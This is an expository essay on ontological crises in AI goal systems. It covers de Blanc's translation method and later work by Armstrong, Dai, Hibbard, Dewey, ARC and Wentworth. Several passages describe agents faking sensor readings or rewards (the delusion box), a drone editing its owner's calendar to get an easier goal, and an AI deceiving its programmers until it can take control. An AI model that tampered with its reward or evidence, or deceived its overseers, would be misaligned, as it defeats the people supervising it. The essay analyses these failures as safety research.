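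The sums run over all actions. The first half measures how well the old model simulates the new one, and the second half measures the reverse.

The formula printed in the paper is slightly different and can't be right. Its sensor terms compare A₁ with φ⁻¹A₀φ and A₀ with φA₁φ⁻¹. In the corridor, φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀ has three rows, so their product is undefined. Even if the dimensions matched, the product wouldn't make sense, because A₀φ already gives probabilities of sensor readings, and φ⁻¹ translates states. De Blanc's prose describes the workable version, in which A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

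### The corridor gets longer

The agent's goal in the four-square corridor is to stand at the right end, so square d has a utility of 1 and the others 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares, 1 to 5. De Blanc thought it most plausible that the agent should still stand at the right end. One might, at a stretch, argue for the square next to it, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected. Any other answer seemed counterintuitive to him.

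He searched for the maps by *hill-climbing*, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the result until none of them helps. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that beats its neighbours but not every alternative. It found several of these, and de Blanc published the best result from ten runs. In the table below, the columns headed 1 to 5 are his φ. The last column holds the old utilities, and the bottom row the new ones:

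| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Old utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The new end squares match the old ones, squares 2 and 4 match b and c, and the new middle square is about half b and half c. The utility of a new square is the sum of each number in its column times the old utility in the same row. For the middle square, this is 0.503 × 0 + 0.496 × 0 = 0. Square 5 translates to d with certainty, so its utility is 1. The agent should therefore walk to the right end, as de Blanc had hoped.

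The map in this example depends heavily on the agent's sensors. Suppose a map translated square 4 to d, so that the agent would stop one step short of the end. The old model would then predict that an agent in square 4 sees the right end, while the new model is certain that it sees neither end. The divergence would be infinite, which rules out the map. The method therefore had little chance of getting this goal wrong, because the agent can see when it has reached the end. De Blanc wanted a method for goals that go beyond what an agent perceives, and the corridor example doesn't test such a goal.

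### How good is the translation?

The published φ⁻¹ translates in the other direction:

| | a | b | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With both maps, one can check how well the old model simulates the new one. Suppose the agent is in square 3 and moves right. In the five-square model, this takes it to square 4. To simulate the move, φ first maps square 3 to b or c with roughly equal probability. Moving right then leads from b to c, or from c to d. Finally, φ⁻¹ maps c to square 4 most of the time, and d to square 5. The simulation therefore makes square 5 the most likely result, at about 50 percent, while the correct square, 4, gets only 36 percent and square 3 about 14 percent.

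With the published maps in the formula, almost all of the disagreement comes from the movement terms, and the sensor terms are close to zero. The movement terms add up to about 5.3 when the four-square model simulates the five-square one, and to about 1.6 the other way round. The first total is expected to be larger because four squares can't represent five distinct positions.

De Blanc pointed out that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. Full recovery would make the product of the two maps an identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. He called both products close to an identity matrix, which is fair for φφ⁻¹ but generous for φ⁻¹φ. The diagonal of φφ⁻¹, which starts and ends in the old model, is 1, 0.851, 0.856 and 1. The diagonal of φ⁻¹φ, which starts and ends in the new model, is 1, 0.715, 0.276, 0.715 and 1. An agent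 in the middle square of the new model has only a 27.6 percent chance of returning to it, and a 36 percent chance of landing one square to the left.

The printed φφ⁻¹ also contains an error. Its third column (0.137, 0.142, 0.856, 0.001) adds up to 1.136, but the probabilities in a column must add up to 1. Multiplying the published maps gives about 0.001 instead of 0.137. This is probably a copying error, and it doesn't affect φ or the new utilities.

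It matters more that de Blanc didn't publish the other local optima. They may have been slightly worse versions of the same map, or they may have translated the goal differently. In the second case, an agent using this method could end up with a different goal depending on the random numbers that started its search.

The corridor example is also a very mild crisis. The agent had miscounted the squares, but the new model still has squares and a right end. In the quantum example, the things the goal refers to disappear. De Blanc never returned to that example, and his method doesn't yet apply to it, because it handles only models with a finite number of states. He left it to others to extend the method to continuous models.

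### Translating before the agent starts

For practical use, de Blanc envisioned an agent that would start with a family of possible models and a probability for each. The programmers would define the utility function on one model, and the procedure would translate it to all the others before anyone switched the agent on. This differs from the case with only two models, where the agent seems to discover the new model first and repair its goal afterwards.

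For example, the family could contain corridors of every length from four squares to a hundred. The programmers would specify utilities for the four-square corridor, and the procedure would fill in the other 96. An agent that later counted five squares would already have utilities for that length, so it would never lack a usable goal.

This is closer to the institute's ideal of a goal fixed in advance than the word "crisis" suggests. But it works only if the family includes the true model, or a good enough one. An agent whose family contains only straight corridors, of any length, has no utilities for a corridor that forms a ring. To protect the temperature-controlling agent, its programmers would have had to include quantum physics from the start. De Blanc wanted agents that could go beyond their programmers' models, but an agent restricted to a prepared family can do so only within limits.

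### What de Blanc conceded

De Blanc wrote that he intended "not to close the book on ontological crises, but rather to open it". He called his method ad hoc and noted that it covers only a certain class of models and is not computationally tractable for large ones. The corridor example needs two maps with 20 entries each. A model of a room with 20 features, each of which can be on or off, has 2²⁰ states, or about a million, and a map between two such models has about a trillion entries.

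De Blanc also conceded that a goal can stop working simply because the agent learns. He thought a powerful agent would have to be able to replace its model, so he couldn't dismiss this as a problem for badly designed systems.

De Blanc did not concede that learning changes what an agent wants, as Wang later argued, or that no translation can succeed. He did not discuss mathematical proofs of an AI's safety or name any of the institute's critics, and he cited only Hutter's introduction to AIXI. The only way he gave to recognise a correct translation was to compare it with intuition, as he did for the corridor.

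The open problems de Blanc lists include agents whose sensors or motors change, models that divide time into steps of different sizes, and efficient ways to map larger models. He also suggested that programmers might use a single model and give utilities to only some of its states, leaving the agent to generalize to the rest. That would remove the distinction between not knowing which model is right and not knowing which state the world is in, but the agent would still need a rule for generalizing.

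The institute still regarded the problem as open. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* warned that teaching an AI values with examples described in terms of its own world model is "a brittle solution" if that model may change. Arbital stated that nobody had even a candidate formula for carrying a utility function over to a new representation. This is a little unfair to de Blanc, who had published a formula for small finite models, but it is true for the physics that concerned them both. Pärnpuu found in 2016 that the literature was still small and superficial. He thought the problem was not yet a practical one because programmers could change a system's representation of the world by hand.

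De Blanc also wanted to know how people cope with such crises, because the answer might help people build agents that maximize human values. Pärnpuu gives the example of a devout Christian who helps the poor and goes to church because of the Bible, and then stops believing in God. She may go on helping the poor out of decency or concern for the common good. She decides which goals to keep by thinking about why each one mattered to her. De Blanc's φ cannot use such reasons, because it compares only the two models' predictions.

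## Which goals survive de Blanc's translation?

De Blanc tried his method on only one goal, standing at the right end of the corridor. But his map φ depends only on the two models, so anyone can apply it to other goals. The new utilities below come from multiplying his published φ by the old utilities and rounding, and do not appear in his paper.

| Goal | Old utilities, a to d | New utilities, 1 to 5 |
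| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand away from both ends | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Stand as far right as possible | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 1 |
| Stand on the second square from the left | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.50, 0, 0 |
| Stand on the third square from the left | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.50, 1, 0 |

The first goal survives intact. The second appears to as well, since the agent still walks to the right end and still prefers every square to the one on its left. However, the squares are no longer evenly spaced in value, which gives the agent attitudes to risk that its programmers never specified. Suppose someone offers to toss a coin and move the agent one square left or right. In the old model, an agent in square c is indifferent, because the average of 1/3 and 1 is 2/3, the same as staying. In the new model, an agent in square 4 accepts, because the toss is worth 0.75 and staying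 only 0.67. In square 2 it refuses, because the toss is worth 0.25 and staying 0.33.

The last goal is more troublesome. An agent that wanted the second square from the left still goes there, but one that wanted the third now goes to the fourth.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the programmers meant. Square c was both the third from the left and the second from the right, and no square in the longer corridor is both. Suppose the programmers chose c because it has a charging socket, which the agent can't see. If the square missing from the old model lies to the left of the socket, the socket is in square 4 and the agent finds it. Otherwise the socket is in square 3, and the agent stops one square away. Neither model shows which side the missing square is on, but square 4 still gets full utility under φ.

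The sensors account for most of the difference between these goals. They identify the two ends, so φ can match the ends with confidence. The squares in between all look alike, so φ can place them only by their distance in steps from each end. Square 3 is two steps from both ends, and the old corridor had no such square. If φ translated square 3 wholly to c, the old model would predict that one step to the right leads to the right end, when it actually leads to square 4. Translating it wholly to b causes the same problem on the left, so φ divides it between b and c.

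The division also depends on how de Blanc measured disagreement. Two days after he released *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, a user called jimrandomh posted it on the forum LessWrong. One reader asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, since it isn't symmetrical and he hadn't discussed how that would affect an AI.

The choice of measure affects some goals. Kullback-Leibler divergence sets no limit on the penalty for a confident wrong prediction. A milder measure would add up the probability that each simulation puts on wrong results. By that measure, where lower is better, de Blanc's published maps score about 4.6. A cruder pair, which translates square 3 wholly to c and translates a, b, c and d back to 1, 2, 3 and 5, scores 4. Its mirror image, which translates square 3 wholly to b, also scores 4. Under the first pair, an agent that wanted c,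 the third square in its old model, values squares 3 and 4 equally. Under the second, it wants only square 4. An agent that wanted the right end still goes there under all of these maps.

Another reader in the same discussion agreed that the problem was important but thought the search for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature", because it runs into so many hard philosophical problems. The reader wondered whether de Blanc took the approach seriously or meant it only as a teaching device. The charging socket example gives the complaint some support, because even a better algorithm could not locate the socket from the same two models.

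### A diamond and a perfect fake

De Blanc's formula compares only how states follow one another and what the agent senses in them, so it can't use any difference in value between states that are alike in both respects.

Suppose an agent guards a box. In its old model, the box may contain a real diamond, which is worth 1, or a fake, which is worth 0. Both look the same to its sensors, and nothing the agent can do turns one into the other. The new model has the same two states under different names. One possible φ matches real with real and fake with fake, and another swaps them. Both reproduce every prediction perfectly, so they get the same score. The random numbers that start the search determine which φ the agent ends up with, and if it is the one that swaps them, the agent prefers the fake.

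The two models in this example are identical apart from the names, which should be the easiest case. De Blanc required φ to match such models exactly, but there are two exact matches here, and he ruled out using the names to choose between them.

The agent could tell the stones apart if its models recorded where they came from. If buying from a mine always leads to the "real" state and buying from a forger always leads to the "fake" one, swapping the two states produces wrong predictions, so the formula rules out the swap. The limit therefore applies only to states that arise in the same way, look the same and have the same consequences. Such states may be rare in the world but are probably more common in an agent's model, which leaves out most of the world's history.

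A more serious problem arises when the new model merges the two states because the distinction never helped to predict anything. It then has a single state, "the box contains a sparkling stone", and φ has to divide this between the two old ones. Let p be the probability that φ gives to "real". When the new model simulates the old one, the disagreement for each action is

ln(1/p) + ln(1/(1 − p))

which is smallest when p is one half. Every sparkling stone is now worth 0.5, so the agent will settle for whichever is cheaper to obtain. The people who wanted diamonds would be better off with an agent that noticed it had lost the distinction and asked them what to do.

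### Goals about things that do not exist

The entries in each column of φ add up to 1, so every new state gets a weighted average of old utilities. The method can't indicate that a new state corresponds to nothing in the old model, or that the thing the goal was about doesn't exist.

Pärnpuu called goals of this kind "warrantless". His examples include a machine built to find his sister, when he has no sister, and a machine that someone in the Middle Ages might have built to eradicate disease by killing witches. He thought the second machine would eventually discover that killing witches had no effect, because it measured its success by the level of disease. A machine whose only goal was to reduce the number of witches would have no such independent standard. Pärnpuu considered these goals faults in how people had built the system, and therefore a marginal special case. But the builders could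 have avoided the fault only by knowing that there are no witches.

Tegmark's AI, which wants souls to go to heaven, shows what φ does with such a goal. A very small version of its old model has three states:

- a person is alive, which is worth 0;
- the person is dead and the soul is in heaven, which is worth 1;
- the person is dead and the soul is elsewhere, which is worth 0.

The AI can take the person to church, in which case the soul goes to heaven, or do nothing, in which case the soul goes elsewhere. The AI's sensors show only whether the person is alive. The new model has no souls, so its only states are "alive" and "dead", and both actions lead from "alive" to "dead".

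De Blanc's formula again produces an even split. "Alive" keeps its utility of 0, and "dead" gets 0.5. The AI no longer cares whether anyone goes to church, which is reasonable, but it now prefers everyone dead to everyone alive. In the old model, it gained nothing from the death of someone who had never been to church, because the utility was 0 whether that person was alive or dead.

The mismatch between the models would not reliably warn the AI that a translation is meaningless. The total disagreement here is 6 × ln 2, or about 4.2. In the corridor, where the translation of the original goal was right, the movement terms added up to about 6.9. The corridor has more states, but even the average per movement is nearly the same, at 0.42 for the souls and 0.38 for the corridor. No threshold would reliably separate the two cases, because the formula measures how well the models predict each other,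 and the old model predicted everything the AI could see.

A reader of a later LessWrong post distinguished parts of a world model that turn out not to be fundamental from parts that turn out not to be real, and thought the second case far harder. A better translation procedure might rescue a goal about temperature, which belongs to the first group, but not one about souls or witches.

### Smooth goals

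Thomas Colthurst objected to the method in a 2013 post, which LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* lists under October 2018. His smaller objection was that an agent shouldn't have to construct φ at all. He thought of the agent as a scientist, and the evidence that persuades a scientist to adopt a new theory usually also suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities and for turning accelerations into new velocities.

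This is a good suggestion for physics, where people who propose a theory usually explain why the old one worked as well as it did. An agent that learned relativity from a textbook would find that explanation there, but one that found its new model by searching through millions of programs might have better predictions without any explanation of how the two models are connected.

Colthurst's larger objection was that even a correct φ can produce the wrong utilities. Suppose the agent believes it is on a line with positions 0 to 9, and the utility of each position is its number. It then discovers that the positions actually run from 0 to 99. The natural map divides the new position by ten and rounds down, so positions 90 to 99 all have utility 9. An agent that wanted to get to the far end stops at 90, because the last nine steps gain it nothing. Colthurst thought the agent should value position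 x at x/10, so that every step still adds utility.

A reader replied that de Blanc's φ assigns probabilities, so the utilities can change gradually instead of jumping. They do change gradually in the corridor, where the middle square gets 0.50, halfway between its neighbours, although the steps along the corridor are not all equal. But the formula doesn't reward smoothness. The middle square gets an intermediate value because that improves the predictions, and in a larger model the best predictions might come from a φ that makes the utilities jump.

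To get smooth utilities, Colthurst proposed that programmers also specify preferences about the form of a translated goal, such as a preference for utility functions that are smooth, symmetrical or simple to compute. He accepted that this gives programmers more to decide. If they make an agent cautious about gambling with resource X and it later discovers resource Y, they have to decide whether it should be equally cautious with Y, and he saw no predetermined right answer.

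### How much harm a bad translation could do

In October 2011, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asked what would happen if approaches like de Blanc's failed. He sorted the possible failures in a short LessWrong post with thanks to Owain Evans, and Pärnpuu later reprinted his table:

| Result of the crisis | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI can't understand the world | Very unlikely | None |
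| The utility function is scrambled, and the AI can't influence its value | Uncertain how likely | Low |
| The utility function is scrambled, and the AI can influence its value | People may detect the change | Very high |
| The utility function gains a lot of noise | Hard to detect | Maximal |
| The utility function gains some noise | Small chance that it isn't so bad | High |

Armstrong thought the first case unlikely because the AI's own observations would probably have caused the crisis, and an AI that can discover a better model should be able to use it. He considered a very noisy goal more dangerous than a completely alien one because the noisy goal still resembles the original, so people may not notice anything wrong. The agent that misses the charging socket by one square is a harmless example, since anyone watching it walk along the corridor would think it was working properly. Armstrong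 considered a slightly noisy goal less dangerous than either because some of the safety precautions built into it might still work.

Armstrong made these judgments informally and gave no probabilities. His readers found the two reassuring entries at the top too optimistic. One suggested that an AI that could barely influence its utility might still gather resources in case it found a way. Another pointed out that an AI has many parts, and if its overall goal stopped guiding its actions, a part such as the memory manager might end up controlling its behaviour. Pärnpuu thought the typology was useful but needed further development.

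Armstrong's example was an AI that tries to maximise pleasure over time and knows only Newton's physics, in which time passes at the same rate for everyone. The AI then learns from relativity that a clock on a fast spaceship runs slow compared with clocks on Earth. At about 87 percent of the speed of light, one hour for the passengers takes two hours on Earth. Armstrong imagined that the AI might respond by accelerating happy people to nearly the speed of light, or by forbidding them to move.

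Either response could follow from a reasonable reading of the goal. If the AI measures how long a pleasure lasts by Earth's clocks, each hour of pleasure a passenger experiences counts as two, so the AI has a reason to put happy people on spaceships. If it counts the hours that people experience before some date on Earth, passengers lose half their hours, so the AI has a reason to keep everyone still. At the speeds people normally travel, the two readings give almost the same answers, and no choice made before the AI learned relativity would have revealed which one the programmers meant.

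Kaj Sotala, who was then working for the institute, wrote the draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* in reply to Goertzel. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel had complained that the institute kept talking about minds picked at random. He wanted to build a roughly human-like mind with a friendly-looking goal system and raise it carefully. Sotala argued that this too would very likely go wrong, because the AI's goals would be defined in terms of its own concepts. Even an AI with most of its world model right might destroy humanity if it understood "time" differently from humans.

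He argues that human concepts are complicated, and that most have no fully satisfactory definition. What people say and do is compatible with many different versions of a concept, so an AI without human habits of generalising would probably learn the wrong one. Nobody could reliably check this, because the AI's concepts would be as hard to read as ours. The AI could then exploit any remaining difference between its concept and ours.

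If Sotala was right, de Blanc's standard is too low. De Blanc wanted φ to nearly match models that are nearly the same. That seems sensible for prediction, but a powerful agent looks for the state with the highest utility rather than a typical one, and a state may score highly because the translation got it wrong. Sotala's point about checking is also awkward for de Blanc, who knew that programmers may not understand a model the agent has learned. Anyone can see that square 5 is the right answer in the corridor, but the programmers would have to trust the procedure in a model with a million unfamiliar states.

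One of Sotala's readers asked why an AI told to "Make people happy" couldn't work out what its makers meant and do it. Sotala replied that an AI doesn't interpret its programming, because the programming is what the AI *is*. Hungry people, he argued, don't first ask what hunger evolved to do. He added that if he discovered he was a robot a scientist had built for some purpose, he would not want to rewrite his values to suit the scientist.

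This answers the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI will automatically do what its makers meant, but it doesn't show that small conceptual differences usually end in disaster, a claim the outline makes without evidence. A later comment in the thread gave examples of existing software that works well without sharing our concepts, such as Google Maps, which correctly handles "Take me to McDonald's". Another reader, who had a background in computer science, found the whole draft too fuzzy because it never defined the AI it was about. The argument is strongest for an agent that pursues its goal to extremes, and an AI with more modest aims could probably tolerate some conceptual differences, as people do with one another.

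### How people manage

De Blanc had hoped to learn from the "cognitive algorithms" people use in their own ontological crises, but Wei Dai, in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), doubted that people have such algorithms.

Dai imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains coins, furniture, people and pets. A prankster then replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The utility function was written to take a list of objects with shapes and colours, so the robot crashes when the function receives something else.

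People have learned particle physics without crashing because, according to Dai, they never really replaced their old model. In everyday life they still divide the world into themselves, other people and "dumb matter", and their values apply to these categories. They use physics when they need it to improve particular predictions. They can therefore care about someone's pain without deciding which arrangements of particles count as pain. Similarly, they can be selfish simply by treating whatever they label "self" differently from everything else, while an AI that models only particles would first need a detailed description of itself.

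If Dai was right, studying people won't give programmers the procedure de Blanc was looking for, but it does suggest that an AI could keep the familiar model for its goals and use a better one for its predictions. Dai called the human method "rather clever", but expected it to fail in a future where some people have a vast number of copies or merge into group minds. A selfish person with a million copies would have to decide which of them were "self". Some cases already cause difficulty. When a reader asked for an example, the replies included the question of when a fetus can feel pain.

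Many people who lose their religion rebuild their goals, which seems to be a counterexample. LessWrong calls loss of faith "a clear example" of an ontological crisis. Dai considered it a mild one at most, because a world of people and matter is very similar with or without gods. One reader objected that someone who derives every duty from what God wants would have no duties left without God. Dai questioned whether anyone's values work like that. He thought religious people also care about many other things and fall back on those. This would explain why believers usually recover, and it suggests that an AI with a single precisely defined goal would not.

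Testing a translation against human judgment, as de Blanc did, also has a limitation. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that people who write about the problem typically choose examples where it seems fairly obvious how humans would want to resolve the crisis. The longer corridor is one of these. Such examples can show that a method fails, but a method that passes them may still go wrong when people have no clear answer.

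Dai thought there might be no way to translate human values into physics that people would find principled enough to accept, because evolution put human world models together haphazardly. He still hoped that someone would discover a general procedure for moving from any world model to any other, since it might solve many ethical problems at once.

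## Can a goal be specified so that a new world model does not disturb it?

De Blanc started with a goal written for one model and translated it for the next. Other researchers looked for goals that an agent could keep using no matter which model it adopted. Their proposals tie the goal to the agent's percepts, a description of the world, evidence about what people want, or a concept that every good model must contain.

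### Percepts

An agent that adopts a new model of physics usually keeps its old sensors. Suppose the engineer gives the 20-degree device the goal "the thermometer reads 20". The device can still use this goal after its model no longer includes atoms, because it still receives the reading as a number.

De Blanc's example of such an agent was Hutter's AIXI. At each step, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward, then receives an observation and a reward. To calculate expected reward, it considers every computer program that could have produced its experience so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. New evidence may lead it to drop one program for a completely different one, but every program outputs rewards, so AIXI always has a number to maximise.

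The device can also reach its goal by putting the thermometer in a cup of warm water while the room stays cold. De Blanc rejected percept-based goals because of this problem. A reward, he wrote, comes from "an external system that the agent may seek to manipulate". He noted that people and other animals also learn from rewards, but only in part.

In 2011 Ring and Orseau made this worry more precise with an imaginary "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, summarised their argument. Suppose the box can supply a reward of 1 at every step, honest work earns 0.6 on average, and the agent believes with probability p that the box exists. Trying to use the box is worth at least p, while working honestly is worth at most 0.6p + (1 − p), because without a box the agent might earn as much as 1. Trying the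 box therefore has the higher expected reward once p exceeds about 0.71, and the agent can raise p by exploring.

Ring and Orseau argued that the same happens to agents that want to see a goal reached or to predict their next observation correctly. The exception was an agent that seeks knowledge, because it has little to learn from observations it made up. Hibbard pointed out that these arguments were not complete proofs.

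Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that punishing the agent whenever it tampers with its reward would only encourage it to deceive and placate its programmers until it was strong enough to take control.

### A description of the world

Hibbard submitted his paper in September 2011, less than four months after de Blanc released his, and didn't cite him. He wanted to stop agents from deluding themselves, which led him to the problem of writing a goal for a model the agent has yet to learn.

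He began with his dogs, whose happiness mattered to him. They were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen. He judged their happiness from his mental picture of them, not from what he saw at that moment. He could therefore watch a film without mistaking it for news about the dogs, and he had a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of them.

Hibbard's agent works in two stages:

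1. The agent learns a model from its history h of actions and observations. It looks for the program q with the highest value of P(h | q) × 2^−|q|, where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce this history and |q| is the program's length. The winner is a short program that fits the evidence well.
2. The agent computes utility from the states of that model. Since it can't observe those states directly, it averages over them according to their probabilities.

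In one of his two examples, the environment contains a hidden switch that is either on or off. The environment sets the switch at random every fourth step and leaves it unchanged in between. The agent scores a point whenever its last action matches the switch. The agent has a sensor that shows the switch's position, but it can make the sensor show anything.

If the agent leaves the sensor alone, it matches the switch on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps faking the reading, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. An agent whose goal was to make the sensor show a match would fake the reading, but this agent's goal concerns the switch in its model, so it needs an accurate sensor. Hibbard acknowledged that two examples do not prove that a class of agents will behave this way. He also noted that in a fully predictable environment, an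 agent that has learned the correct model gains nothing from further observation.

The second stage needs a utility function before the agent has a model. Hibbard solved this by having programmers write *specifications*, descriptions that the agent matches against its model once it has one. His example was a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. A specification could include an address, photographs, recordings or mathematics. As the agent learns more, it may match the same specification to a different part of its model.

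If the engineer describes temperature as whatever makes thermometer readings rise and people take off their jumpers, a device with a quantum model can look for something that fits. This is an advantage over a formula about atoms, but De Blanc's φ can't use such descriptions.

However, Hibbard left the matching to other people's algorithms, and matching is much of the difficulty. He acknowledged that a specification may match nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. It may also match several things. He expected designers to know enough about the physical world to avoid such cases, but they could be wrong, as an engineer in the 1780s would have been in thinking it safe to assume that caloric exists.

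Hibbard also proved, under certain assumptions, that his agent would never choose to alter its utility function. The agent judges such a change by the future it would bring, as in Bostrom's argument, but it judges a new world model by how well the model explains the past. It can therefore replace its model without changing its utility function. But neither rule governs how the agent matches the utility function to things in the new model. If the agent attaches "John Smith" to the wrong man, it will look after that man instead, even though its utility function is unchanged.

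Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), accepts that errors in the model become errors in the utility function. Even a model without serious errors is an approximation, because the agent's experience and computing power are limited. The utility it computes therefore only approximates what the designers intended. The book still calls model-based utility functions the ethical choice for advanced AI.

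The specification must also refer to something beyond the agent's own signals. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that even a utility function over states can favour self-delusion. If the states include the reward signal and utility is simply higher when the signal is higher, the agent does best by fixing the signal at its maximum.

The institute welcomed this line of work. Its paper *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside agents that maximise reward, because they may hijack the reward, and assumes a utility function over "states of affairs", for which it cites Hibbard. Hibbard, who had attacked the institute in 2003 for leaving an AI's values undefined, was now supplying part of a definition. But he ended his 2011 paper by saying that nobody can prove how an agent will behave while the laws of physics are unsettled. He also hoped that someone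 would combine his framework with Wang's ideas about limited knowledge and resources.

### Evidence about what people want

The institute's other citation on this point was Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey argued that reinforcement learning produces agents whose only real goal is reward, and that such agents will often work against us. He proposed "value learners", which start without knowing their utility function and treat their experience as evidence about it.

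The passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* explains that a value learner has a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on the agent's history. To choose an action, the agent considers every history that might follow. It scores each history with all the functions in the pool, weighting each function by the probability it would have if that history occurred.

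The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* uses the example of a drone that has to bring its owner a sandwich at home or at work. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the owner wants the sandwich at work. Delivery to the right place is worth 10 and to the wrong place 0, so flying to work has an expected value of 6 and flying home 4. If the drone can ask first, and interrupting the owner subtracts 1, asking has an expected value of 9. The drone therefore asks, for much the same reason as the AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 design.

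Suppose the drone can edit the owner's calendar, and its programmers told it to treat calendar entries as nearly conclusive evidence. If the drone writes "working from home", it becomes almost certain that the home function is correct. Flying home then scores almost 10, more than asking, even if the owner is hungry at the office. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes shifting the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy, as the drone does here, from tampering directly with a reward.

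To prevent it, the programmers would have to specify that an entry the drone made itself doesn't count as evidence. A value learner can pursue a utility function that nobody has written down, but only if its designers tell it what to treat as evidence, a condition Dewey acknowledged in his abstract.

Dewey's method keeps the agent from committing too early to a misstated goal. It helps with an ontological crisis only if the pool contains a function that still makes sense in the new model. If a device is unsure how much caloric its owner wants, that uncertainty does not help it when it learns that caloric does not exist. The programmers could add functions for many kinds of physics, but they would have to say what counts as evidence for each function in terms the device can still interpret.

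The institute continued to study value learning. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares discussed ways to build systems that learn values and identified open problems, particularly for systems that learn from labelled examples.

### The old concept inside the new model

One can try to find the old concept again in the new world model instead of avoiding it. Soares and Fallenstein called this the *ontology identification problem*. They asked how to locate the things a goal refers to inside a given world model, and which kinds of model make this possible.

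Their example was the diamond-making agent. They chose diamonds because the goal is concrete and lets researchers set philosophical questions aside. The remaining task is to measure how much diamond exists after the agent has acted.

The agent's world model, however, is a computer program that has predicted the agent's observations well. If the program simulates classical atoms, it may store a list of their positions, and a researcher who finds the list can count the diamonds. If it simulates quantum physics, it may have no such list, and then nothing in its memory is labelled "carbon", even though the diamonds still exist. De Blanc's method compared two small tables, but Soares and Fallenstein wanted a method that would work on unfamiliar programs.

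In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) restated the problem for neural networks and called it "eliciting latent knowledge". They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI may in some sense represent the theft even though the video it predicts looks normal.

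ARC wanted to train a "reporter" that reads the network's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on cases where they know the answer. But in those cases, a reporter that predicts what a person watching the video would believe gives the same answers as a truthful one, so both do equally well in training. Their answers differ only when the camera fools people, which is when people need the truth. ARC looked for a training method that would reliably produce the truthful reporter and did not find one that it trusted in the worst case.

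### Concepts that must translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked which concepts are certain to have a counterpart in another model. They imagined two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains them with hidden variables of its own, called *latents*. Wentworth and Lorell assumed two things:

- **Agreement on observables.** Alice's and Bob's models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂.
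- **Mediation.** In each model, someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁. The latent accounts for everything that connects the two parts.

Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out hers, whichever latent Bob happens to use. The main theorem states that she can be sure of this if and only if her latent also meets a third condition:

- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

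A *natural latent* satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

For example, suppose a house has two rooms and central heating. Both rooms are warm when the heating is on and cold when it is off. Each room also has a lamp that someone switches at random. X₁ is whether the kitchen is warm and whether its lamp is on, and X₂ is the same for the bedroom. Alice's latent is whether the heating is on. It mediates because only the heating connects the rooms, and it is redundant because it can be determined from the warmth of either room.

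Bob might use a different latent, such as the heating together with the kitchen lamp, or the complete state of the kitchen. Either one shows whether the heating is on. Any permitted latent must show this, because one that didn't would not explain why the rooms are always warm at the same time.

Suppose Alice's latent is the heating together with the kitchen lamp. This latent still mediates, but it isn't redundant, because the bedroom doesn't reveal the kitchen lamp. If Bob keeps track only of the heating, nobody can recover the lamp from his latent, and Alice's guarantee no longer holds.

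Bob may always use X₁ as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more from seeing it. He may also use X₂. A latent that Alice can recover whatever Bob does must therefore be redundant, meaning that it can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version that allows for errors. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, compared with about 1 bit for someone who has seen nothing. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

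The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias, and the majority is approximately redundant. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority.

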